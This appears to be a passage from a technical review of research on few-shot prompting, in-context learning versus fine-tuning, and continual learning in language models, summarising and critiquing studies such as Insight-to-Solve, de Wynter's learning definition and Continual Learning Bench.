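*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge's verdicts may depend on its prompt, so the judge needs checking too. Hua and colleagues got similar results with two different judges and compared the verdicts with those of human annotators. The annotators' results also show that average accuracy can stay stable even when rewording the prompt changes which questions the model gets right, because the gains and losses can cancel out. Only 73% of questions received the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates, and only 52% did on a hard science test.

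Hua and colleagues did not vary the order of examples, so their results don't directly explain what Lu and colleagues found. Scoring is probably a smaller problem in Lu and colleagues' experiments. After four labeled reviews, the model's next word is very likely to be a label, and its usual mistake was choosing the same label too often.

### Examples that mainly show the format

Scoring can also make examples look more useful than they are. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that common test software took the last number in a reply as the answer to a maths problem. Without examples, models often put the answer in a box, as the instruction asked, and the software misread it. Worked examples raised the scores partly because they led models to end with a phrase such as "So the answer is 12".

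Once Cheng and colleagues fixed the scoring, recent models such as the Qwen2.5 family usually did at least as well without examples. Examples with better solutions, written by stronger models, brought little or no gain over using none. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" made little difference in most tests, so the models seem to have made little use of the content. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still benefited from worked solutions.

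Examples still help on some classification tasks. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's scores by 1% to 3%, with slightly larger gains on subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm. Qwen3-8B's scores often rose by over 10%, though in one setting its score for classifying questions fell by 4.27%.

### Worked solutions can harm reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five such models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. They gave the models high-quality worked solutions to similar problems.

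Accuracy fell for every model on both tests. One worked solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16% on AIME and 1% to 5% on GPQA. Three worked solutions lowered it by up to 35% on AIME and by 4% to 8% on GPQA. Even the largest model, with 32 billion weights, got worse with more examples, though its developers had trained it on reasoning in the same style.

Wang and colleagues identify two kinds of failure. The model may treat a similar problem as the same problem and copy steps from its solution, or it may fail to extract the useful method. In one case, the worked problem forbade choosing two adjacent chairs, and its solution listed the forbidden pairs. The new problem forbade choosing three consecutive chairs, so the model should have listed forbidden triples, but it forbade adjacent pairs.

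Their example of copying is less convincing. The task was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model took the idea of splitting the digits into two groups that each sum to 18 from the worked solution, and applied it to the odd and even positions. This step is correct, although Wang and colleagues call it a mistake. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The digits sum to 36, so the difference must also be even, which leaves only 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need four different digits that sum to 7, which is impossible. The model may still have copied the step without justifying it, and it also had to make the last digit even.

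The experiment also doesn't control for prompt length, so part of the loss may come from the longer prompt and not from the solutions.

To fix the problem, Wang and colleagues keep the worked solution out of sight when the model writes its own. Their method, Insight-to-Solve, has three steps:

1. The model compares the two problems and lists what they share and where they differ.
2. It uses this comparison to extract methods from the worked solution that might help.
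3. It solves the new problem with this advice but without the worked solution.

An extended version then has the model suggest, check and make improvements to its reasoning. The table compares this version with two methods that use no examples. One answers directly, and the other generates 32 answers and takes the most common:

| Model | Test | Direct answer | Extended Insight-to-Solve | Most common of 32 |
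|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | AIME 2025 | 42.0% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | AIME 2025 | 36.0% | 42.7% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | GPQA Diamond | 51.3% | 55.2% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | GPQA Diamond | 59.5% | 63.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | GPQA Diamond | 39.0% | 42.4% | 41.9% |

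The method turns a loss into a gain, but voting did better in four of the six cases with a similar number of calls to the model, so much of the gain may come from extra computation. The basic version did beat a vote among three answers on both tests, though by at most 0.2 points on GPQA.

Differences in the models and examples may explain why Wang and colleagues found that models copy from examples, while Cheng and colleagues found that models ignore them. Wang and colleagues used reasoning models and chose solutions to closely matched problems as examples, which gives a model more to copy.

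Examples can also harm performance on very easy tasks. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models who had won a short penalty shootout. Some versions had strange rules, such as a point for every miss. Adding three correctly answered questions to the prompt lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 81.8%.

That comparison is biased against the examples, because the few-shot questions came only from the harder half of the original set. The two reasoning models provide better evidence, because both had scored 100% without examples under every set of rules. The selection of harder questions therefore can't easily explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored between 88% and 98% with examples. Albright and colleagues suggest that the models were unfamiliar with this style of prompt, but they did not test this.

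### Do examples distort the model's representations?

One intuitive explanation for such losses is that examples push the model's internal representation of the query away from the right answer. If so, a bigger push should do more harm. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tested this on 12 open models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, which had to sort Ukrainian news texts by topic and predict the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases.

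Among the ten models that gave valid answers, examples raised average accuracy by 23.9 points on news but by only 3.4 on legal text. Some of the news gain probably came from learning the format or the labels. Mistral 7B scored 6.9% on news without examples, below the roughly 14% expected from guessing among the seven topics, and 54.4% with them. The legal examples may have helped less because Ovcharov cut each one to 300 characters.

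Only Llama 3.3 70B did worse on both tasks, losing 2.5 points on news and 1.0 on legal text. Qwen3 14B lost 0.5 on legal text. None of these losses was statistically significant, so the experiment shows no clear case of harm.

To measure the push, Ovcharov compared the model's hidden state h at the point of answering with and without examples:

shift = 1 − cos(h without examples, h with examples)

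The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, which gives a shift of 0. A longer prompt may change the hidden state whatever it contains, so Ovcharov also measured the shift with random text of the same length in place of the examples. Subtracting this from the shift with examples gives the "content delta", which is intended to measure the effect of what the examples contain. For Llama 3.3 70B, the shift was 0.319 with examples and 0.252 with random text, so the content delta was 0.067. For IBM's Granite 8B, the shifts were 0.610 and 0.087, so the content delta was 0.523.

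The total shift hardly predicted the gain on news. Models with a larger content delta tended to gain more (correlation 0.65), the opposite of what the distortion idea predicts. But this correlation is based on ten models, and it falls to 0.50 without Granite.

The subtraction is also questionable because it ignores direction. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) without examples, (0.8, 0.6) with examples and (0.8, −0.6) with random text. Both shifts are 0.2, so the content delta is zero, even though the examples and the random text moved the hidden state in very different directions. The experiment is good evidence against treating every large shift as damage, but it can't rule out that shifts in some directions do harm.

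Ovcharov also blocked Llama 3.3 70B's attention from the last token to the examples. Accuracy on news rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the 58.3% the model scored without examples. This suggests that the examples were lowering accuracy, but the rise amounts to only seven of 204 answers.

### Shortcuts from uniform examples

Examples can also mislead by being too similar. Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, tested a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights on questions about compass directions. If you walk south along the east shore of a lake, the water is to the west, but on the east shore of an island it is to the east. Someone who had seen only lake examples might learn to answer with the direction opposite the shore's, which is wrong for islands.

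The researchers gave the model 16 examples from a single lake template and tested it on five other templates. Accuracy fell from 7.35% with no examples to 3.75%. They conclude that the model learned a rigid shortcut, a case of negative transfer, in which learning one task worsens performance on another.

The shortcut can't have been the lake rule, though, because three of the five test templates follow it, and a model that always applied it would have scored 60%. Guessing among the eight directions would have scored 12.5%. The examples may instead have reinforced a cruder habit, such as repeating a direction from the question, which was already the model's most common error without examples.

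With 400 examples, accuracy rose only to 12.8%, about what the model would score by always giving the same answer. Andreakis and colleagues found that it answered "south" to 3,380 of the 4,800 questions, although all eight directions appeared equally often as answers in the examples. The examples still came from a single template. The result is a warning, but it comes from one very small model on a task it could hardly do, so it can't be used to estimate how often uniform examples do harm.

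### When the rule changes partway through

Correct examples can also interfere with one another if they follow different rules. *When Context Sticks* studied this in small transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions of two variables. Each test prompt began with up to 20 examples of a linear function and then switched to a quadratic one:

y = w1x1 + w2x2, then y = (v1x1² + v2x2²) / √3

The network had to predict an output of the quadratic function. Given only quadratic examples, it was almost perfectly accurate after a few. Putting linear examples first increased the error. Further quadratic examples reduced the error again, but each helped less than the one before, and recovery was slower after more linear examples.

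An ideal Bayesian predictor would have the same difficulty if it assumed that every prompt follows a single rule. In the earlier case of reversed labels, each example multiplied or divided the odds by three, so after ten examples of the old rule, the predictor needs ten of the new one just to return to its starting odds. This behavior suited the transformers' training, in which no prompt contained a switch, but the recurrent network that Younger and colleagues trained recovered quickly whenever the function changed.

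The transformers trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest after a switch to a quadratic function. They did much worse after a switch to a linear function, which suggests they had forgotten some of what they had learned about linear functions. Those trained on a random mixture from the start recovered least.

These results don't measure how strongly large language models are affected, but a similar effect has appeared in one. Coleman and colleagues (2023), cited in *When Context Sticks*, gave short stories with questions to Vicuna, a model with 13 billion weights. Vicuna could answer perfectly when given one story at a time, but its accuracy fell to about 75% with eight stories in the same prompt. Summarising the earlier stories did not prevent the decline, but deleting old ones stabilised performance.

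### Checks before relying on a few-shot prompt

Running the same queries without examples is the simplest check. Without it, GPT-5.4's legal results and the losses on AIME would both look like limits of the model. To score the two prompts equally fairly, it helps to keep separate counts of wrong answers and answers the software could not read.

With 200 queries and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so a small difference between the prompts with and without examples may be due to chance. Comparing the two prompts query by query can detect smaller differences than comparing their average accuracies. If the model answers seven queries correctly only with the examples and none correctly only without them, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time.

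The user should then repeat the test with several orders and formats and report the range as well as the average. A format that works for one model should be tested again on any other. If accuracy varies widely, how often the model gives each label will show whether bias is responsible, and calibration may help if the model's probabilities are available.

The examples should vary in wording and structure as well as in their answers, and it is better to delete examples of an outdated rule than to leave them at the top of the prompt. Some test cases should differ from the examples in ways that real cases might, as in de Wynter's study of distribution shift. For instance, if every example is about a lake, some test cases should be about islands.

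## Learning in context compared with changing the weights

A model's weights are the same after it answers a prompt as before, so it isn't obvious that it has learned anything. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), de Wynter argues that it has, though not robustly. The argument runs as follows:

1. To learn a task is to make few errors on new cases after seeing examples, whatever distribution the new cases come from.
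2. This definition doesn't specify where the learner keeps what it has learned, so a frozen model with examples in its prompt can qualify.
3. Only experiments can show how well it meets the definition. In these, accuracy rose with more examples, but it fell when test cases differed from the examples, and it varied widely between formally similar tasks.
4. Four different models behaved alike, so the weakness comes from something they share, which is autoregression, the practice of producing an answer one token at a time from the text so far.

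The definition adapts a standard one from learning theory, called probably approximately correct learning:

Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here f is the learner, E is a set of test cases, ε is the error rate we will tolerate, and δ is the highest probability of exceeding ε that we will accept. In the usual version, the examples and the test cases come from the same distribution. De Wynter requires the condition to hold for test cases from any distribution, which is a much harder standard, although De Wynter presents it as a mere rewording. If every example is a string of fewer than ten characters, countless rules fit them all but give different answers for longer strings, so no learner can pick the right rule without a suitable prior.

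The second premise seems right. A nearest-neighbour program also adjusts no weights. It stores examples and looks up the one closest to a new input, and it is generally considered to learn from data.

### De Wynter's experiments

The four models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, and each made 1.89 million predictions on nine tasks. Most inputs were artificial strings, so the models had to rely on the examples in the prompt, which held up to 100. Each task had one test set similar to the examples and four that were increasingly different from them. About 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 95%.

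| Task | GPT-4o, best score | Average over models, best prompt | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 95% | 94% | 87% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Do these purchases leave this balance? | 90% | 81% | 84% |
| Do these operations produce this stack? | 92% | 73% | 72% |
| Is one half the reverse of the other? | 77% | 61% | 72% |
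| Is this a valid path through the maze? | 61% | 63% | not tested |
| What is the final balance? | 20% | 16% | not tested |

The conventional methods were decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. They beat the models' average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter tried them, but they were trained on 2,000 examples.

Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, and replacing the instructions with random words made little difference once there were enough examples. Both results are good evidence of learning. However, GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example had a negative label, which is evidence against learning. A model relying only on these examples would always answer "no", so GPT-4o was presumably also using the instructions or its prior knowledge.

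Distribution shift lowered accuracy less than the word "brittle" suggests. De Wynter reports the effect as the slope of a line fitted across the five test sets. The slope averaged −0.4 for prompts with only examples and −1.4 for chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for reasoning before the answer. The spread of the scores implies that these are percentage points per test set. If so, accuracy fell by about 2 points with examples alone and 6 with chain of thought between the most familiar set and the least. GPT-4o lost about 11 points with chain of thought. These averages include tasks the models could hardly do, which may hide larger losses on the others.

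The unevenness between tasks is also weak evidence of a flaw. De Wynter counts finding "abcabb" and checking a maze as similar because a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states, can do either. But finding "abcabb" takes only seven states, to track how much of the pattern has just appeared, while the maze task involves a new maze every time. There is no reason to expect a model to learn both equally well from 100 examples. The conventional methods' scores also varied, from 72% to 95%.

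The weakest step is blaming autoregression, because the four models are also all transformers pretrained on large amounts of text, and the study included no other kind of language model. The conventional methods are not autoregressive, yet they also got worse under distribution shift on every task but one. So did TabPFN, which doesn't generate its answers token by token. De Wynter left out reasoning models, and expects them to do better but to remain uneven and sensitive to shifts. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that these four models learned from examples in a single call but did not meet a very demanding definition of learning.

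### Whether fine-tuning adds new abilities

Fine-tuning faces a similar doubt, because it may only bring out what a model could already do. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured how adaptation changes a model's hidden state h for each input x. They split the change into two parts:

h_adapted(x) − h_base(x) = shared shift + remainder(x)

The shared shift is the average change in the hidden state over all inputs. If one input's hidden state moves by (4, 1) and another's by (4, −1), the shared shift is (4, 0).

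The researchers fine-tuned 18 language models on 17 tasks using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Keeping only the shared part of what LoRA added preserved 85% of the gain in accuracy. Training only one constant vector per layer gave 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models.

On ordinary tasks, then, much of fine-tuning also seems to select an ability the model already has. The shared shift doesn't account for all of the gain, since removing it still left 61%. The shift preserved less of the gain, 74%, when the task was an arbitrary letter cipher or lookup table, which a model could learn only from the training data. A constant vector trained directly on such a table did as well as LoRA, so the success of a constant shift doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge.

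In-context learning relied more than fine-tuning on changes specific to each input. The difference between them is not that in-context learning only selects existing abilities while fine-tuning always creates new ones.

### Reversing facts and drawing inferences

The two methods can lead a model to different conclusions from the same facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The model saw each name before its description, then had to pick the right name from four when given only the description.

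The model was almost always right with the whole dataset in its context, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, which is far worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names that had come after descriptions elsewhere in the training data.

The training objective helps explain this. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director" makes the description more probable after the name, but doesn't directly make the name more probable after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use attention to locate the description and retrieve the name next to it.

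In-context learning also did much better than fine-tuning on simple syllogisms. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. The advantage was smaller on a richer set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, in which nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse these facts, perhaps because they could also work out the answer from related facts in the training data. Neither method did well on categories about which the model had learned only one fact.

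The advantage also depended on the model and the vocabulary. A smaller Gemini model did worse in context than after fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words considerably reduced the larger model's in-context accuracy.

Lampinen and colleagues found a way to get much of the benefit of both methods. They had a model rephrase and reverse the facts and work out their consequences in context, then added the results to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on this larger set often beat in-context learning. The weights can therefore hold the facts in a usable form, but a model has to do the extra reasoning before training.

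Fine-tuning can also make a model disregard its prompt. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives the example of a prompt stating that someone called Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg and then asking where Cxx1h lives. The original model answered Kjheergg with near certainty, while the fine-tuned model assigned it a probability of only about 16% and gave another city, Kxxh, about 64%. Disregarding the prompt is useful if the prompt is wrong, but harmful if Cxx1h has moved to Kjheergg.

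### Learning an artificial language

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning had an advantage over in-context learning. They argue that earlier comparisons conflict partly because the two methods received unequal data or too little training. They wrote grammars that generate strings of arbitrary tokens and gave the same strings, through fine-tuning or in the prompt, to 18 open models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion weights.

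A low loss on correct strings doesn't show that a model has learned a grammar, since its loss on incorrect strings may be just as low. The researchers therefore paired correct strings with near misses that differed by one edit. Their score, AUC, is the chance that a random correct string gets a lower loss than a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the correct strings have losses of 1.0 and 1.4 and the incorrect ones 1.2 and 1.8, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is 0.75.

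With enough training strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, average scores for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. These results used different amounts of data, but most models also scored higher with fine-tuning when the number of strings was the same, and the gap grew as strings were added. Three models with about 7 billion weights scored nearly as well in context as they did after fine-tuning.

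Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the resulting languages. The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original.

This tie is less informative than it sounds, because the new rules couldn't be inferred from the training strings, so even someone who knew the original grammar perfectly would have to guess. In the Gemini experiments, by contrast, the reversed facts followed logically from what the model had seen. "Generalising beyond the training data" therefore means different things in the two studies. When Ghosh and colleagues tested whether models could judge if one English sentence implies another, fine-tuning did generalise better to unfamiliar data.

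The two studies agree about unfamiliar vocabulary. Ghosh and colleagues found that in-context learning was worst when the language used tokens that were very rare in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same, while fine-tuning was much less affected. The difference in models may matter too, since Ghosh and colleagues used fairly small models without instruction tuning, and in-context learning also lost some of its advantage in the smaller Gemini model.

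Fine-tuning is therefore better when there are many examples of one stable task, especially if the task uses unusual symbols. In-context learning works better when a capable model must combine a modest number of facts in ways nobody anticipated.

### Persistence and cost

A model does not retain what it learns in context, so someone has to pay to process the same examples at every use. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues compare this lack of persistence to long-term memory loss.

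If a prompt contains 1,000 examples of 50 tokens each, the model must process 50,000 extra tokens for every query. Fine-tuning on the same examples ten times processes 500,000 tokens, at roughly three times the computation per token because training also has to calculate how to change the weights. That equals the computation for 1.5 million prompt tokens, so fine-tuning uses less total computation after about 30 queries.

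Storing the processed examples for reuse moves this point much further away, but the model must still hold them in memory and attend to them for every answer. Fine-tuning also requires the developer to store the new weights and train again when the examples change, whereas a user can correct a prompt immediately.

### Turning a context into weights

The implicit weight change that Dherin and colleagues derived depends on the query, and the model never stores it. Other researchers have built systems that turn a context into an actual weight change and then reuse that change.

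Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adapter*, trained a second network to do this in one pass, without fine-tuning for each new context. A frozen language model reads the context and produces a hidden state h for every token. The second network turns these into a change to a weight matrix:

ΔW = A(h1h1ᵀ + ... + hMhMᵀ)B

A and B are matrices learned beforehand, and the formula omits a step that keeps the numbers in a workable range. Because the hidden states are summed, ΔW has the same dimensions whether the context has 100 tokens or 10,000. The network was trained on web text to produce weight changes that let the altered model reproduce or continue a passage without seeing it.

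With up to 32,000 tokens of documents compressed into its weights, the model scored 31.5 out of 100 for word overlap when answering questions about them, compared with 19.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. In tests on past conversations, the method used a quarter of the computation and memory needed for a prompt with the full history. Compression loses some detail because a fixed number of weights can't exactly record an arbitrarily long text.

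A robot policy called RoboTTT, described by Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, instead keeps a small set of "fast weights" that change as it works. At each step t, the policy computes a key K, a value V and a query Q, as attention does. It adjusts a small network f so that the key produces the value, then applies f to the query:

Wt = Wt−1 − η∇‖f(Kt) − Vt‖², output = f(Qt)

In the simplest case, f multiplies its input by a single weight W. If W starts at 0, the key is 1, the value is 4 and the step size η is 0.25, one update changes W to 2. A second update with the same key and value changes it to 3. Repeating an example therefore increases its effect on W, and the computation needed for each step doesn't grow with the length of the history.

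RoboTTT's context covered 8,000 time steps. Given one video of a person assembling a circuit in a new configuration, it succeeded in six of ten attempts, while the comparison policies never succeeded. On three assembly tasks, it averaged 79% of the available points, compared with 42% for a policy that used only the current moment.

These updates are literally gradient descent, so RoboTTT falls outside in-context learning as defined here. But the fast weights return to their starting values before every new attempt, so this learning is as temporary as learning from a prompt, even though it changes weights.

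### Continual Learning Bench

Lasting improvement requires a system to carry experience from one job to the next. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six series of related problems. It is separate from CL-bench, the similarly named test of new rules and knowledge. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and scores higher if it needs fewer trial queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

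Every system ran twice, once keeping its experience and once starting afresh on each problem. The difference, as a share of the room for improvement, is its gain:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If the maximum score is 1 and a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, its gain is 25%. The "reward" in the table below instead measures performance, on a scale where 0% is GPT-5.4's score without experience and 100% is the maximum score.

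| Model | How it kept experience | Gain | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which summarises long histories | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes that the model rewrites | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
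| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history in context | 6.2% ± 3.8 | −5.6% | $15.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notes that the model rewrites | 9.4% ± 3.0 | −0.2% | $13.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. It came first, but its advantage is less consistent when methods are compared on the same model. Mem0 matched the full history on gain with GPT-5.4, and notes were slightly better than the full history with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the margins of error overlap. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still had Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in first place, but it listed a gain of 22.4% for Mem0, against 18.9% for GPT-5.4 with its full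 history.

The evidence against ACE is much stronger because ACE cost over three times as much as keeping GPT-5.4's full history and produced less than half the gain. Snorkel AI quotes Asawa's explanation that designers probably built many such systems without a clear target to optimise.

Even the best system captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Agents often read too much into their latest observations or held on to early mistakes despite feedback. On a series about patient survival, the leading system learned almost nothing. But an ideal learner would also fall short of 100%, because it has no experience to use on the first problem and has to learn again after each change.

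### The dispute over lasting learning

People disagree about whether a long enough context could make weight updates unnecessary. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, thinks it is a serious gap that models don't update their weights as they work. He argues that much of an employee's value comes from what they learn on the job. For example, a video editor who has spent six months with a client knows preferences that would be very hard to put in a prompt.

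Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that continual learning is necessary. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that broad pretraining and reinforcement learning, combined with learning within a long context, might be enough. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* also says Patel overemphasizes the issue.

Context length is a real but shrinking obstacle for Amodei's side. If a job generates 30,000 tokens of text per working day, a million-token window fills in about 33 working days. Six months, or about 125 working days, would take nearly four million tokens, and video would take far more. The harder problem is using what the window contains. Some models lose accuracy as their input grows, and the agents in Continual Learning Bench failed to make use of even short histories.

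The evidence for Patel's side is also incomplete. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that updates weights, so the low scores they report don't show that such methods would do better. Their series also had at most 120 problems, far less than six months' work. After plain fine-tuning, models could not reverse the facts about fictional celebrities, which a new employee could do easily.

A system can combine learning in context with changing the weights. In the augmented training that Lampinen and colleagues tried, the model works out in context what new facts imply, and training then stores the results in the weights. A deployed system could do the same with its own experience, but it would also need a way to discard conclusions that turn out to be wrong, which is easier in a prompt than in the weights.
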